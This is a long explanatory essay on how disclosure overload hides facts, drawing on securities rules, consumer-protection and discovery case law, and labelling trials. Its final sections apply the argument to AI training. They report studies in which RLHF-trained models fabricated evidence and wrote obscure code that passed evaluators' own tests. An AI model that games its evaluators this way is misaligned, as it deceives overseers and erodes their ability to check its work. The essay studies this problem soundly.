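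The justices thought that under a lower standard, managers who feared lawsuits might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Suppose that 20 facts about a merger would probably matter to shareholders and another 400 only might. A shareholder with time to read 42 facts could read all 20 important ones if the company disclosed only those. If it disclosed all 420 in random order, the shareholder would see, on average, two of those 20.

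Troy Paredes, a law professor who later became an SEC commissioner, developed this concern in *Blinded by the Light* (2003). He argued that securities regulation focuses on what companies disclose and pays too little attention to how investors use it. He drew on psychological research in which people with too much information took shortcuts and sometimes made worse decisions. That research supports the justices' concern but doesn't show which disclosures the SEC should cut. Professional investors, unlike the people in many of these experiments, can also divide up the reading or use software.

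The SEC's plain-English rule of 1998 instead tries to improve the writing while keeping the facts. Companies must write the cover pages, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, without legal jargon or multiple negatives. This helps against obfuscation but much less against overload, since a company can write 200 pages of plain English. Annual reports continued to grow for years after the rule took effect.

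### The SEC's 2026 proposals

The SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, uses the avalanche warning to argue for shorter filings. He cited it in January 2026, in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, when he announced a review of the main list of facts that companies must disclose outside their financial statements. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), he added that investors struggle with today's long reports or ignore them. He was interested in a "materiality overlay", which would let companies skip any listed item that was immaterial in their case.

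Atkins admits that this would shorten filings only if companies left things out, and that many copy their competitors' disclosures. The overlay would also let each company decide which facts are trivial. A company with the same motive as the seller in Persson's model of deliberate overload could keep the trivia and omit the damaging fact, arguing that it was immaterial.

Some of the SEC's formal proposals rely much less on the argument about information overload. In May, it proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. In Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, Atkins defends the change as giving companies more flexibility. Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) puts the projected saving at about $198,000 a year per company.

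A second proposal from May would extend lighter disclosure requirements to more companies. Mondaq reports that the SEC estimates the share of public companies in the least regulated of its main filing categories would rise from 64.6% to 80.8%. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) begins by weighing investor protection against the burdens of registration. HSF Kramer's *The SEC Proposed Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) reports that the agency expects many companies to disclose less, but thinks that more companies going public would outweigh this. The SEC is therefore treating reduced disclosure as a drawback, whereas shorter reports would themselves benefit investors if overload were the main problem.

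Overload matters more in the November proposal on executive pay, which the SEC (2026) says would give investors clearer, shorter disclosures and reduce companies' costs. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) quotes Atkins calling the current rule "bloated". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees in *U.S. Chamber Commends SEC Executive Compensation Rulemaking* (2026) that the requirements have become too complex to give investors a clear picture.

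The pay proposal would reorganise some facts, replacing the main four tables with three new ones, and remove others. Most companies would report on two executives instead of five or more. The reporting threshold for an executive's total perks would rise from $10,000 to $150,000, so a company that provided $140,000 worth of private flights would generally no longer have to disclose them. Whether that helps investors depends on whether they care about the flights and whether they would otherwise have missed something more important.

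Objectors mostly argue that investors want this information. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports a count by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach, in which 99.5% of the more than 170,000 original comment letters sent as of August 8 opposed semiannual reporting. People who write to a regulator are not a random sample of investors, and their letters don't show how many quarterly reports they read. But the proposal would also delay facts that investors now get after three months, which would hurt anyone who uses them.

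The Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects to a September proposal that would end the requirement to send shareholders a separate annual report. The SEC argues that the company's formal filing already contains the financial information. But the separate report is usually easier to find and read, and dropping it could leave shareholders with only the filing. Other critics doubt that disclosure rules keep companies from going public, and blame the ease of raising money in lightly regulated private markets.

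### Small print and the net impression

Consumer law protects people even if they read much less. Under the Federal Trade Commission's test, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their decision. The agency doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. Courts judge the "net impression" of the whole advertisement, which can be false even if every statement is true.

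In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the sellers had mailed about 4.4 million offers of internet access. Each contained a cheque, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. According to small print on the back, anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to pay a monthly fee for the service. About 225,000 people and small businesses cashed or deposited one.

The sellers lost even though the small print was accurate. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the mailing gave the impression of a refund or rebate. Fewer than 1% of the customers the sellers billed ever logged on to the service. This is strong evidence that they hadn't understood the offer, because people who knowingly pay for internet access normally use it.

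The same court had been less sympathetic in *Freeman v. Time* (1995), a case under California law about a sweepstakes letter. The letter said in large type that the recipient had won more than $1.6 million, and in smaller type that this was true only if they held and returned the winning number. The smaller type was right next to the announcement, and the court thought no reasonable reader would miss it.

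A lender who advertised "5% interest, nothing else to pay this month" and disclosed a $400 fee only on page 140 would have a weak defence under the net impression test. A company that put an equally important fact on page 140 of a proxy statement would have a stronger defence, especially if it referred readers to that page. There is some reason for this difference, because analysts and large investors read proxy statements closely and may alert other shareholders, while most people have to interpret a mailed advertisement on their own.

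### Document dumping in civil cases

Parties to an American lawsuit must give each other the relevant documents they ask for. A company can't lawfully withhold an embarrassing email, but it might try to hide it among a million others. In 1980, the committee that drafts the federal rules of civil procedure cited a report that lawyers often mixed important documents with unimportant ones to obscure the important ones. The rules have since required parties to organise what they produce. Rule 34(b)(2)(E) now requires them either to hand over documents as they normally keep them or to label them to match the categories in the request.

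The first option could reward a company for keeping disorganised files. Sears, an American retailer, tried to benefit from poor filing in *Kozlowski v. Sears* (1976), a case about a child whose pyjamas had caught fire. Asked for records of similar accidents, Sears replied that it filed complaints by customer name and could not easily search them by product. The court refused to let a company avoid its obligations by creating an inadequate filing system.

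Rule 33(d) comes close to directly regulating the work needed to extract a fact. It lets a party answer a written question by pointing to its business records, but only if finding the answer there would take both sides about the same amount of work. The party must also identify the records precisely enough for the other side to locate them as easily as the party itself could. If a lender's accountant can look up its total fee income in ten minutes but an outsider would need three weeks, the lender has to answer the question itself.

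The SEC has broken these rules too. In *SEC v. Collins & Aikman* (2009), it responded to a defendant's request with 1.7 million documents, containing 10.6 million pages, and left him to search them. Its lawyers had already compiled about 175 folders of documents that matched the allegations in its complaint. The judge ordered the SEC to hand over the folders.

Parties that dump documents may have to compensate their opponents. In *Branhaven v. BeefTek* (2013), the plaintiff produced more than 100,000 pages shortly before witnesses were due to testify, in a form that was hard to search. The judge ordered the plaintiff's side to pay some of its opponent's legal costs. Such an order may not deter a party that could lose millions if the other side finds one particular email. To get the order, the other side must also notice the problem and persuade a judge that it is serious.

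### Prosecutors who hand over everything

The Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that helps the accused, known as Brady material after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). Prosecutors who give the defence their whole file have disclosed any Brady material in it, but the defence may never find it.

Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, raised this problem in *United States v. Skilling* (2009). Prosecutors had given his lawyers access to several hundred million pages. One lawyer reading a page a minute would need about 2,500 years of eight-hour working days to read 300 million pages. Skilling argued that prosecutors had effectively suppressed whatever helpful evidence the file contained.

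The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. It held that prosecutors generally have no duty to point out evidence that helps the defense within a larger file. But it also relied on how these prosecutors had made the search easier. The file was electronic and searchable, and they had provided indexes and a set of documents they considered important to either side. The court thought the prosecutors were in no better position than Skilling to find helpful evidence in the rest.

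The court said that prosecutors might still violate *Brady* if they padded a file with pointless material, made it unduly difficult to use, or hid evidence they knew about in the hope that the defence would miss it. The defence will often struggle to prove any of these, because it may not know that a piece of evidence exists, let alone that prosecutors had noticed it.

Another appeals court took the same approach in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Prosecutors had handed over millions of pages, many of which came from the defendants' own company. The court found no sign that the prosecutors had padded the file or made it hard to use. The origin of the documents matters because the defendants may know better than prosecutors where to look in their own company's records.

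Some trial judges have required more. In *United States v. Blankenship* (2015), a case against a former coal executive, the judge ordered prosecutors to identify any Brady material they knew of. The judge in *United States v. Saffarinia* (2020) made a similar order about a file of roughly 3.5 million pages. Prosecutors can point out a helpful document they have already recognised with almost no effort, while finding it could take the defence months. But these orders cover only evidence prosecutors know about, so the defence still has to search for anything they have overlooked.

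## Summary boxes and standard labels

Courts judge a disclosure after someone complains about it, and often have to decide whether the sender hid the important fact. A regulator can avoid that dispute by prescribing the form of the disclosure in advance. The sender still supplies the facts, but a standard label fixes which ones appear, where they go, what units they are in and how much space they take up.

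Suppose every lender had to put a five-line box at the top of page 1, showing the money the borrower receives, the interest, the fees, the total cost in dollars and the repayment date. The lender with the scattered contract would have to do the multiplication itself, and the lender with the buried contract would have to repeat the $400 on page 1. Neither could add sixty other charges to the box. A borrower would find the fee as quickly as in the plain contract, instead of needing almost an hour or seven hours. To omit the fee, a lender would have to leave a line blank or enter a false figure, and both are easier to notice than a sentence missing from 200 pages. Borrowers could also compare two lenders line by line.

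### The annual percentage rate and the credit card box

Since the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, the United States has required lenders to use a standard measure of price, the annual percentage rate (APR), which combines interest and certain fees into one yearly rate. Suppose a lender makes a one-year loan of $10,000 at 5% interest and takes a $400 fee out of the loan. The borrower receives $9,600 and repays $10,500 after a year, so the APR is 10,500/9,600 − 1, or about 9.4%.

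Because the APR is a yearly rate, a one-off fee raises it more on a short loan than on a long one. The table assumes the borrower repays the $10,000 at the end and pays interest at least once a year.

| Length of loan | Interest | Fee | Total cost | APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $250 | $400 | $650 | 13.5% |
| 1 year | $500 | $400 | $900 | 9.4% |
| 2 years | $1,000 | $400 | $1,400 | 7.2% |

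The APR is a good way to compare two loans of the same length, but someone deciding how long to borrow for may learn more from the total in dollars.

American credit card offers must also include a table of the main rates and fees, often called the Schumer box after the politician Charles Schumer. The rate for purchases must be in at least 16-point type, so a bank can't disclose it only in small print. Since February 2010, monthly statements have had to include a second box, on repayment. It shows how long it would take to pay off the balance with only minimum payments and what that would cost, along with the monthly payment and total cost of paying it off in 36 months.

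### Trials with borrowers

Payday lenders lend a few hundred dollars until the borrower's next payday, usually for a fee of $15 to $17 per $100. A $17 fee for two weeks is an APR of about 442%. Lenders already had to disclose the APR when Bertrand and Morse surveyed 185 borrowers by phone for *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (2009). About half said they didn't know the APR on a typical payday loan. Of those who gave a figure, about 40% knew it was high, but another large group had seen the fee without understanding what it meant over a year, and gave a number close to the fee per $100, such as 17%.

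For the main experiment, 77 payday stores in eleven states gave borrowers their cash in specially printed envelopes in 2008. The type of envelope varied at random by store and day, and 1,441 borrowers agreed to take part. One envelope compared the APR of a payday loan, 443%, with the rates on credit cards, car loans and subprime mortgages, all below 20%. Another showed the cost in dollars of borrowing $300, which rises from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months on a payday loan, and from $2.50 to $15 on a credit card. A third showed how often people typically renew a payday loan before repaying it.

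Over about the next four months, people who had received an ordinary envelope borrowed in 54% of their pay periods. The dollar envelope reduced this by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%, and lowered the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, from $235. The APR envelope lowered the amount by $38 and the renewal envelope by $28, but these results were less consistent across Bertrand and Morse's calculations. *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017) reports that in the published version of the study, the dollar envelope reduced borrowing by 5.4 points and the APR comparison had no effect.

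The data came from a single lender, so some borrowers may have gone elsewhere. The dollar envelope worked about as well in the few stores with little or no competition nearby, which suggests that most of the drop came from people borrowing less rather than switching lenders. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out that the effect was limited to people who had borrowed a fairly small share of their income. People who had borrowed a larger share may have been unable to stop.

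The repayment box on American credit card statements also gives costs in dollars, and customers receive it every month. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards with small business cards, which the law did not cover. The share of account holders paying at the rate that would clear their balance in 36 months rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%, but the study found no evidence that overall payments changed. The box saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, while limits on fees in the same law saved them an estimated $11.9 billion, about 200 times as much. Some customers may never have seen the box, because many banks put it only in the full statement, which people who banked online had to open as a PDF.

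Seira and colleagues tested seven messages in an experiment with 167,190 credit cards from a large Mexican bank. They chose customers with a relatively high risk of default, whose interest rates averaged 44% a year. In a survey beforehand, only 3% of these customers said they knew their exact rate. The bank sent each message by itself in an envelope that looked like a monthly statement, and printed the key figures in around 50-point type.

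The table shows the effects a month later for five of the messages. Customers who received no message owed about 17,400 pesos on average, and about 18% of all the cards in the experiment had overdue payments.

| Message | Change in average debt | Change in share with overdue payments |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's interest rate | No clear change | No clear change |
| Months needed to repay at the minimum payment | No clear change | No clear change |
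| "High risk" compared with similar customers | −233 pesos | −1.5 points |
| "Low risk" compared with similar customers | No clear change | +1.4 points |
| Warning that people are overconfident about repaying | −126 pesos | No clear change |

The interest rate message was close to an ideal label because it put one important, little-known fact in huge type, but it had almost no effect. Some customers probably didn't read it, though a few of the other messages, which came in the same envelopes, did change behaviour. Customers who also had a card from another bank reduced their debt by 525 pesos, or about 3%. This is weak evidence because they were one of several subgroups, but people would plausibly respond more when they could move their debt somewhere cheaper.

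Some messages increased late payments. One told customers how long it would take to repay their debt at the minimum payment. Customers thought it would take 13 months on average, when it would take 27, and Seira and colleagues expected the correct figure to make them pay more. Instead, among customers who often paid interest or had large debts, late payments rose by about a percentage point two months after the message, perhaps because the figure discouraged them. More customers also paid late after receiving the "low risk" message, which the bank had proposed and which congratulated them on their behaviour. All the effects in the experiment, good and bad, disappeared within about two months.

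### Trials of shorter documents

Mutual fund prospectuses can run to hundreds of pages. The SEC now lets funds send investors a summary of two to four pages instead, and requires the full prospectus to begin with the same summary. Beshears, Choi and colleagues tested the SEC's proposed format on 186 Harvard staff in 2008 (*How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?*, 2011). Each participant divided one imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another among four bond funds. Each then received a real payment of 0.1% of what one of the two portfolios was worth after either a month or a year.

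| | Full prospectus | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fees on stock funds held for a month | 2.92% | 3.16% |
| Fees on stock funds held for a year | 3.86% | 4.18% |
| Fees on bond funds held for a month | 3.11% | 3.21% |
| Fees on bond funds held for a year | 3.54% | 3.37% |
| Time spent on both decisions | 31.2 minutes | 22.5 minutes |

The summary saved people almost nine minutes, but none of the differences in fees was statistically significant. Most participants made a serious mistake with either document. If an investor sells after a month, a fund that charges 2% on entry has to outperform a fund with no charge by an annualized rate of about 27% just to match it. Participants with a one-month horizon still chose funds with entry and exit charges of 3% on average, which was 2 percentage points more than necessary.

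Participants ranked fees sixth out of eleven factors in their decision, well behind past performance. The summary made the fees easier to find, but it didn't change how much people cared about them or help them work out how a fee would affect them over a month.

Privacy notices have done even worse. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) ran a survey experiment with notices that followed recommended drafting techniques, and with warning boxes about the terms people would least expect. They concluded that none of the techniques "help inform respondents or affect their behavior" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, 2016). Ben-Shahar had already argued publicly that privacy disclosures were useless, and the two researchers worried that readers would distrust results that matched their earlier views. They therefore circulated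 a draft of the paper before collecting any data (University of Chicago Law School, *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*), which makes it less likely that they designed the analysis around a result they wanted.

### How sellers respond to a label

Most of these trials gave information to individual people, so sellers had no reason to change anything. A label on every product could also help people who don't read it, if enough others do and sellers compete for those readers. The compulsory fat labels on salad dressing, for example, reduced the market share of the fattier brands.

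Some evidence suggests a similar effect in lending. Seira and colleagues describe a study by Stango and Zinman of a 1981 change that weakened enforcement of the Truth in Lending Act for finance companies but not for banks. Afterwards, borrowers who tended to underestimate APRs became more likely to pay more for loans from finance companies than for bank loans. The Act had no detectable effect on average interest rates, so disclosing the APR may mainly have protected the borrowers who were easiest to overcharge.

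Sellers can also respond by moving costs into charges the label leaves out. The American APR, for example, excludes late-payment charges. If the lender replaces its $400 fee with late charges that bring in $400 per borrower on average, the APR falls from 9.4% to 5%, but the average borrower pays as much as before.

A label that includes every fee can still have this weakness if it combines them into one number. Mexican workers choose a private manager for their compulsory pension savings. Managers once charged one fee on new contributions and another on the balance, and the government combined the two into a single published index. Fabian Duarte and Justine Hastings (2012), in *Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms*, found that workers had paid little attention to fees before the index was introduced but responded strongly to it. Managers then had a reason to choose whichever mix of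 fees gave the best index, even if their customers paid no less.

In an invented example, the index is the yearly cost for a standard worker who has saved 20,000 pesos and contributes 5,000 a year. A manager cuts its fee on contributions from 10% to 4% and raises its fee on balances from 0.5% to 1.5%.

| Worker | Balance | Yearly contributions | Cost with old fees | Cost with new fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
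| Standard worker used in the index | 20,000 | 5,000 | 600 | 500 |
| Worker with larger savings | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Worker without a job | 20,000 | 0 | 100 | 300 |

The manager's index improves by 17%, while costs rise by 70% for one worker and triple for another. Workers who trust the index would move to this manager even if it cost them more. Publishing separate figures for several typical workers would make it harder for a manager to look better while charging more, but it would also lengthen the label.

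A simpler presentation can still help when it doesn't distort the price. *Financial Literacy, Information, and Demand Elasticity*, by Hastings and Tejeda-Ashton, reports that Mexican workers with little financial knowledge chose cheaper pension funds when they saw fees in pesos instead of percentages. Those choices were hypothetical, but the result agrees with the payday experiment, in which showing costs in dollars worked better than showing APRs.

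Sellers don't always recover lost revenue elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks raised interest rates after the 2009 law limited credit card fees. Their best estimate was that banks recovered about 0% of the lost fees, though their data could not rule out a recovery of up to 61%.

Regulators have to keep deciding what a label should include. Since 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission has required internet providers to display a label with the monthly price, additional charges, typical speeds and data allowance. In October 2025, it proposed dropping several requirements, including that providers list certain state and local fees they pass on to customers and publish the labels in a form that software can read. The SEC's proposal to let companies leave out more of their executives' perks could also let them shift pay into perks and report a smaller total.

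### The dispute over mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reject mandated disclosure itself, not just badly drafted disclosures. One of their reasons is that disclosures accumulate. Someone who read ten two-minute labels a day would spend more than 120 hours a year on them. In testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) said that decades of attempts to simplify disclosures had also failed, and advised lawmakers worried about data collection to look for other solutions.

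Defenders of disclosure reply that the failures come from telling people the wrong thing or at the wrong time. According to Watchdog Arena, an FTC official at a forum with Ben-Shahar gave the example of a house with termites. A buyer who learns about them before the sale can walk away and avoid a lawsuit later. An article described in Public Citizen's *Bambauer et al. Article on Defects in Privacy Disclosures* takes a middle position and argues that a disclosure is valuable if it alerts people to something important without making them overreact.

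Regulators have already tried to act on this reply, but better format and timing have not been enough. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a shift from comprehensive disclosures to short, attractive and well-timed ones, and presents the Mexican experiment as a test of the new approach. The experiment had poor results. The American repayment box is also short, appears regularly and gives amounts in dollars, but it changed very little.

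The trials suggest that a disclosure's effect also depends on what the reader can do with the fact. Shoppers who saw the full price of a hairbrush could put it back on the shelf, and buyers who saw StubHub's fees from the start could pick a cheaper seat. Payday borrowers face a new decision every payday. By contrast, someone with a large card balance needs spare money to repay it faster, and someone reading a privacy notice often has no similar service with better terms. A label makes a fact easier to find but not easier to act on. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's pessimism therefore seems more justified for debts people already have than for prices they see before buying, which the full-price rules for tickets and hotels cover.

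Small effects can still justify a cheap label. Printing a different envelope costs a payday lender very little, and an 11% drop in borrowing is large by comparison. The credit card law shows that limiting a fee can save people far more than describing it, but a regulator has to know which fees are too high, and by how much, to set a limit, and only which facts borrowers need to design a label.

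## Whether hurried evaluation rewards AI answers that are hard to check

Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings, and the raters are often in a hurry. If they give higher ratings to answers whose mistakes are hard to find, training could make such answers more common without anyone wanting it. A lender that buries a fee knows about it and profits when borrowers miss it, whereas an AI system earns nothing from its mistakes and its developers want correct answers.

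The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage its response to a question may read like an excerpt from a news site. Developers then collect people's ratings of the model's answers, often by asking which of two is better. People are too slow and expensive to rate every answer produced during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the result largely as a change of style, and notes that modern models use lists and other formatting heavily.

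Here the language model is the sender, and the evaluator, the person or model that judges its answers, is the receiver. The reward model learns the evaluators' blind spots along with their good judgement.

### How training could favour hidden errors

The argument has four premises:

1. Evaluators have too little time to check everything in an answer.
2. They therefore approve answers that look right, including some that are wrong.
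3. Some ways of writing an answer make its errors harder to find in the time available.
4. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever evaluators approve.

Together, these imply that training will favour writing that hides errors, even if developers don't intend it and the model can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. Whether a model might deliberately evade monitoring is a separate question.

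Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and evaluators approve every right answer and catch half of the wrong ones. They approve 80% of the answers, including 20% that are wrong. If the model's style then changes so that evaluators catch only 30% of its errors, they approve 88% of the answers (60% + 28%), even though the model is still right only 60% of the time.

In general, if *a* is the model's accuracy and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right, then

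approval = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors caught | Answers approved | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| Errors harder to find | 60% | 30% | 88% | 68% |
| More accurate | 76% | 50% | 88% | 86% |
| Errors harder to find, and evaluators reject a fifth of right answers | 60% | 30% | 76% | 63% |

A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell the model with better-hidden errors from the more accurate one. To gain the same eight points through accuracy, the model would have to get 76% of questions right instead of 60%, which may be much harder to learn than a change of style.

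The last row shows that the strategy can fail when evaluators distrust answers they can't follow, because they will then reject some right answers too. In this example, hiding errors no longer helps once evaluators reject more than about 13% of right answers. Obscurity likewise stops being profitable for a seller whose buyers are suspicious enough.

The benefit also shrinks as models improve. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same drop in errors caught would raise approval only from 97.5% to 98.5%. The incentive is therefore strongest on tasks that a model often gets wrong.

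### An early test

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the whole argument on two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. One, based on Llama 2, answered questions about long passages by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

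Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the first model. They had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so someone reading at a normal speed could get through roughly a fifth of one in that time. Ten students with experience programming in Python judged the second model's work. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, some from before training and some from after it, without being told which.

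Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions about passages. One predicted people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other predicted what users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, would prefer. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests available, because evaluators in a trial run had usually written only two or three simple tests.

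| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |
| False positive rate | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than right. They used the full three minutes on passage questions before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

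In a further test on 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead of answers that looked correct. Accuracy rose, approval rose only a little or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed reward, not the training procedure itself, caused the problem.

### Fabrication and obscure code

Much of what misled the evaluators was fabrication rather than truthful concealment. The model that answered questions about passages often invented evidence. In one argument about academic publishing, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The model had also invented evidence before training, but less convincingly, and sometimes the evidence had nothing to do with its answer. Training also made its arguments more consistent. Before training, it might start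 by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed.

Some arguments included real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. This is closer to the palter about residential property, because accurate quotations gave a false impression.

The programs come closest to obfuscation in the experiment. The text of a program determines what it does, so a faulty program discloses its fault to anyone who can work through it. After training, the faulty programs had more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, the named blocks that divide a program into readable parts. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and the trained model's programs tended to pass those. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the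 full set, but it was easier to read and failed the evaluator's first test.

### A rerun with a stronger model

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment and argued that mistakes in the set-up could explain much of the effect. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models did not see the passage, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

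They then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time with the full passages and a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, however, so the original pattern also depended on other details of the set-up.

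Wen and colleagues defend their choices in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. But a hurried person who has the passage can still search it for a quotation, which the reward model could not do.

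The critique casts doubt on whether normal training would produce such answers, but not on the finding that people with the full passages accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. A model that can't see the relevant part of the passage can raise its approval only by being more persuasive, while a model that can see it can also do so by answering correctly. Together, the two experiments suggest that the incentive matters most when the model can't determine the correct answer.

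Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation in their rerun, so it is unclear whether the 28% of their model's answers that were still wrong after training had become harder to notice. They also did not retrain the programming model, which had a different problem. Each program was limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense writing. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

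### What hurried evaluators prefer

Votes on public websites show which answers people prefer when they don't have to check them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from AI systems that search the web. Longer answers tended to win. On the usual reading of their estimate, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar rival would win about 58% of the time. The effect was less than half as strong for simple factual questions.

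Answers with more citations also did better, almost regardless of whether the citations supported the claims. In a model of users' votes based on a sample of about 800 conversations, citations that supported the claim next to them had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.273. An answer typically had about six citations, so checking each for a minute would take six minutes. Wen and colleagues suggest that users of such sites may take only about a minute for the whole evaluation.

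These results are correlations, and longer answers may win partly because they contain more useful material. The preference for length also varies between groups of evaluators. The estimated effect of length was 0.33 in Search Arena but 0.141 on a similar website for questions about scientific literature, where voters favoured citations that supported the text (*SciArena* (2025)). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reanalyses votes from the science website and finds no significant preference for longer answers. Answers with many more citations than their rivals were slightly less likely to win. By contrast, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations.

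Replacing people with AI evaluators does not necessarily help, even though software can process long answers easily. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that reward models scored longer answers higher regardless of quality. It also describes a study by Chiang and Lee in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong and a competing short answer was right.

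### Whether length hides errors

A preference for long answers leads to concealment only if people find fewer errors in them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an AI model's answer was correct. In some of the experiments, the answer came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

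Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people tell right answers from wrong ones as the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right from wrong, so evaluators who approve any answer above a fixed level of confidence would presumably approve more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

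*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people agreed with an AI model more often when it explained its answer, whether or not the answer was right. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation without sources, participants answered correctly 17.2% of the time, less often than when it gave no explanation.

A small experiment suggests that the relationship may not be linear. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers to critical-thinking questions. ChatGPT wrote the answers when its default model was GPT-5. The researchers then made the conclusion wrong in seven of them and left the reasoning unchanged.

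| Length of answer | Wrong answers judged correctly (95% interval) | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% |

People did worst with the short answers, which may have given them too little to check. But the intervals are wide and overlap, and the seven wrong answers were divided among three length groups, so one unusually hard question could have produced much of the difference. The longest answer had only 150 words, which someone can read in under a minute, so the experiment provides little evidence about reports that take an hour to read.

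There is only weak evidence that models have become wordier over time. Borisov and colleagues gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as a question about the largest planet in the solar system, and counted the characters beyond the shortest adequate reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, had the lowest typical excess, at about 23 characters, while GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, had about 87. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the date explained only about 4% of the variation. Several recent models added almost nothing to one-line programming answers, so a capable model doesn't have to be wordy. The extra words also don't hide an answer such as "Jupiter", which the reader can see immediately.

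### Long records of what an agent did

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, give evaluators much more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants worked with an agent that uses a web browser and records its plans, actions and screenshots.

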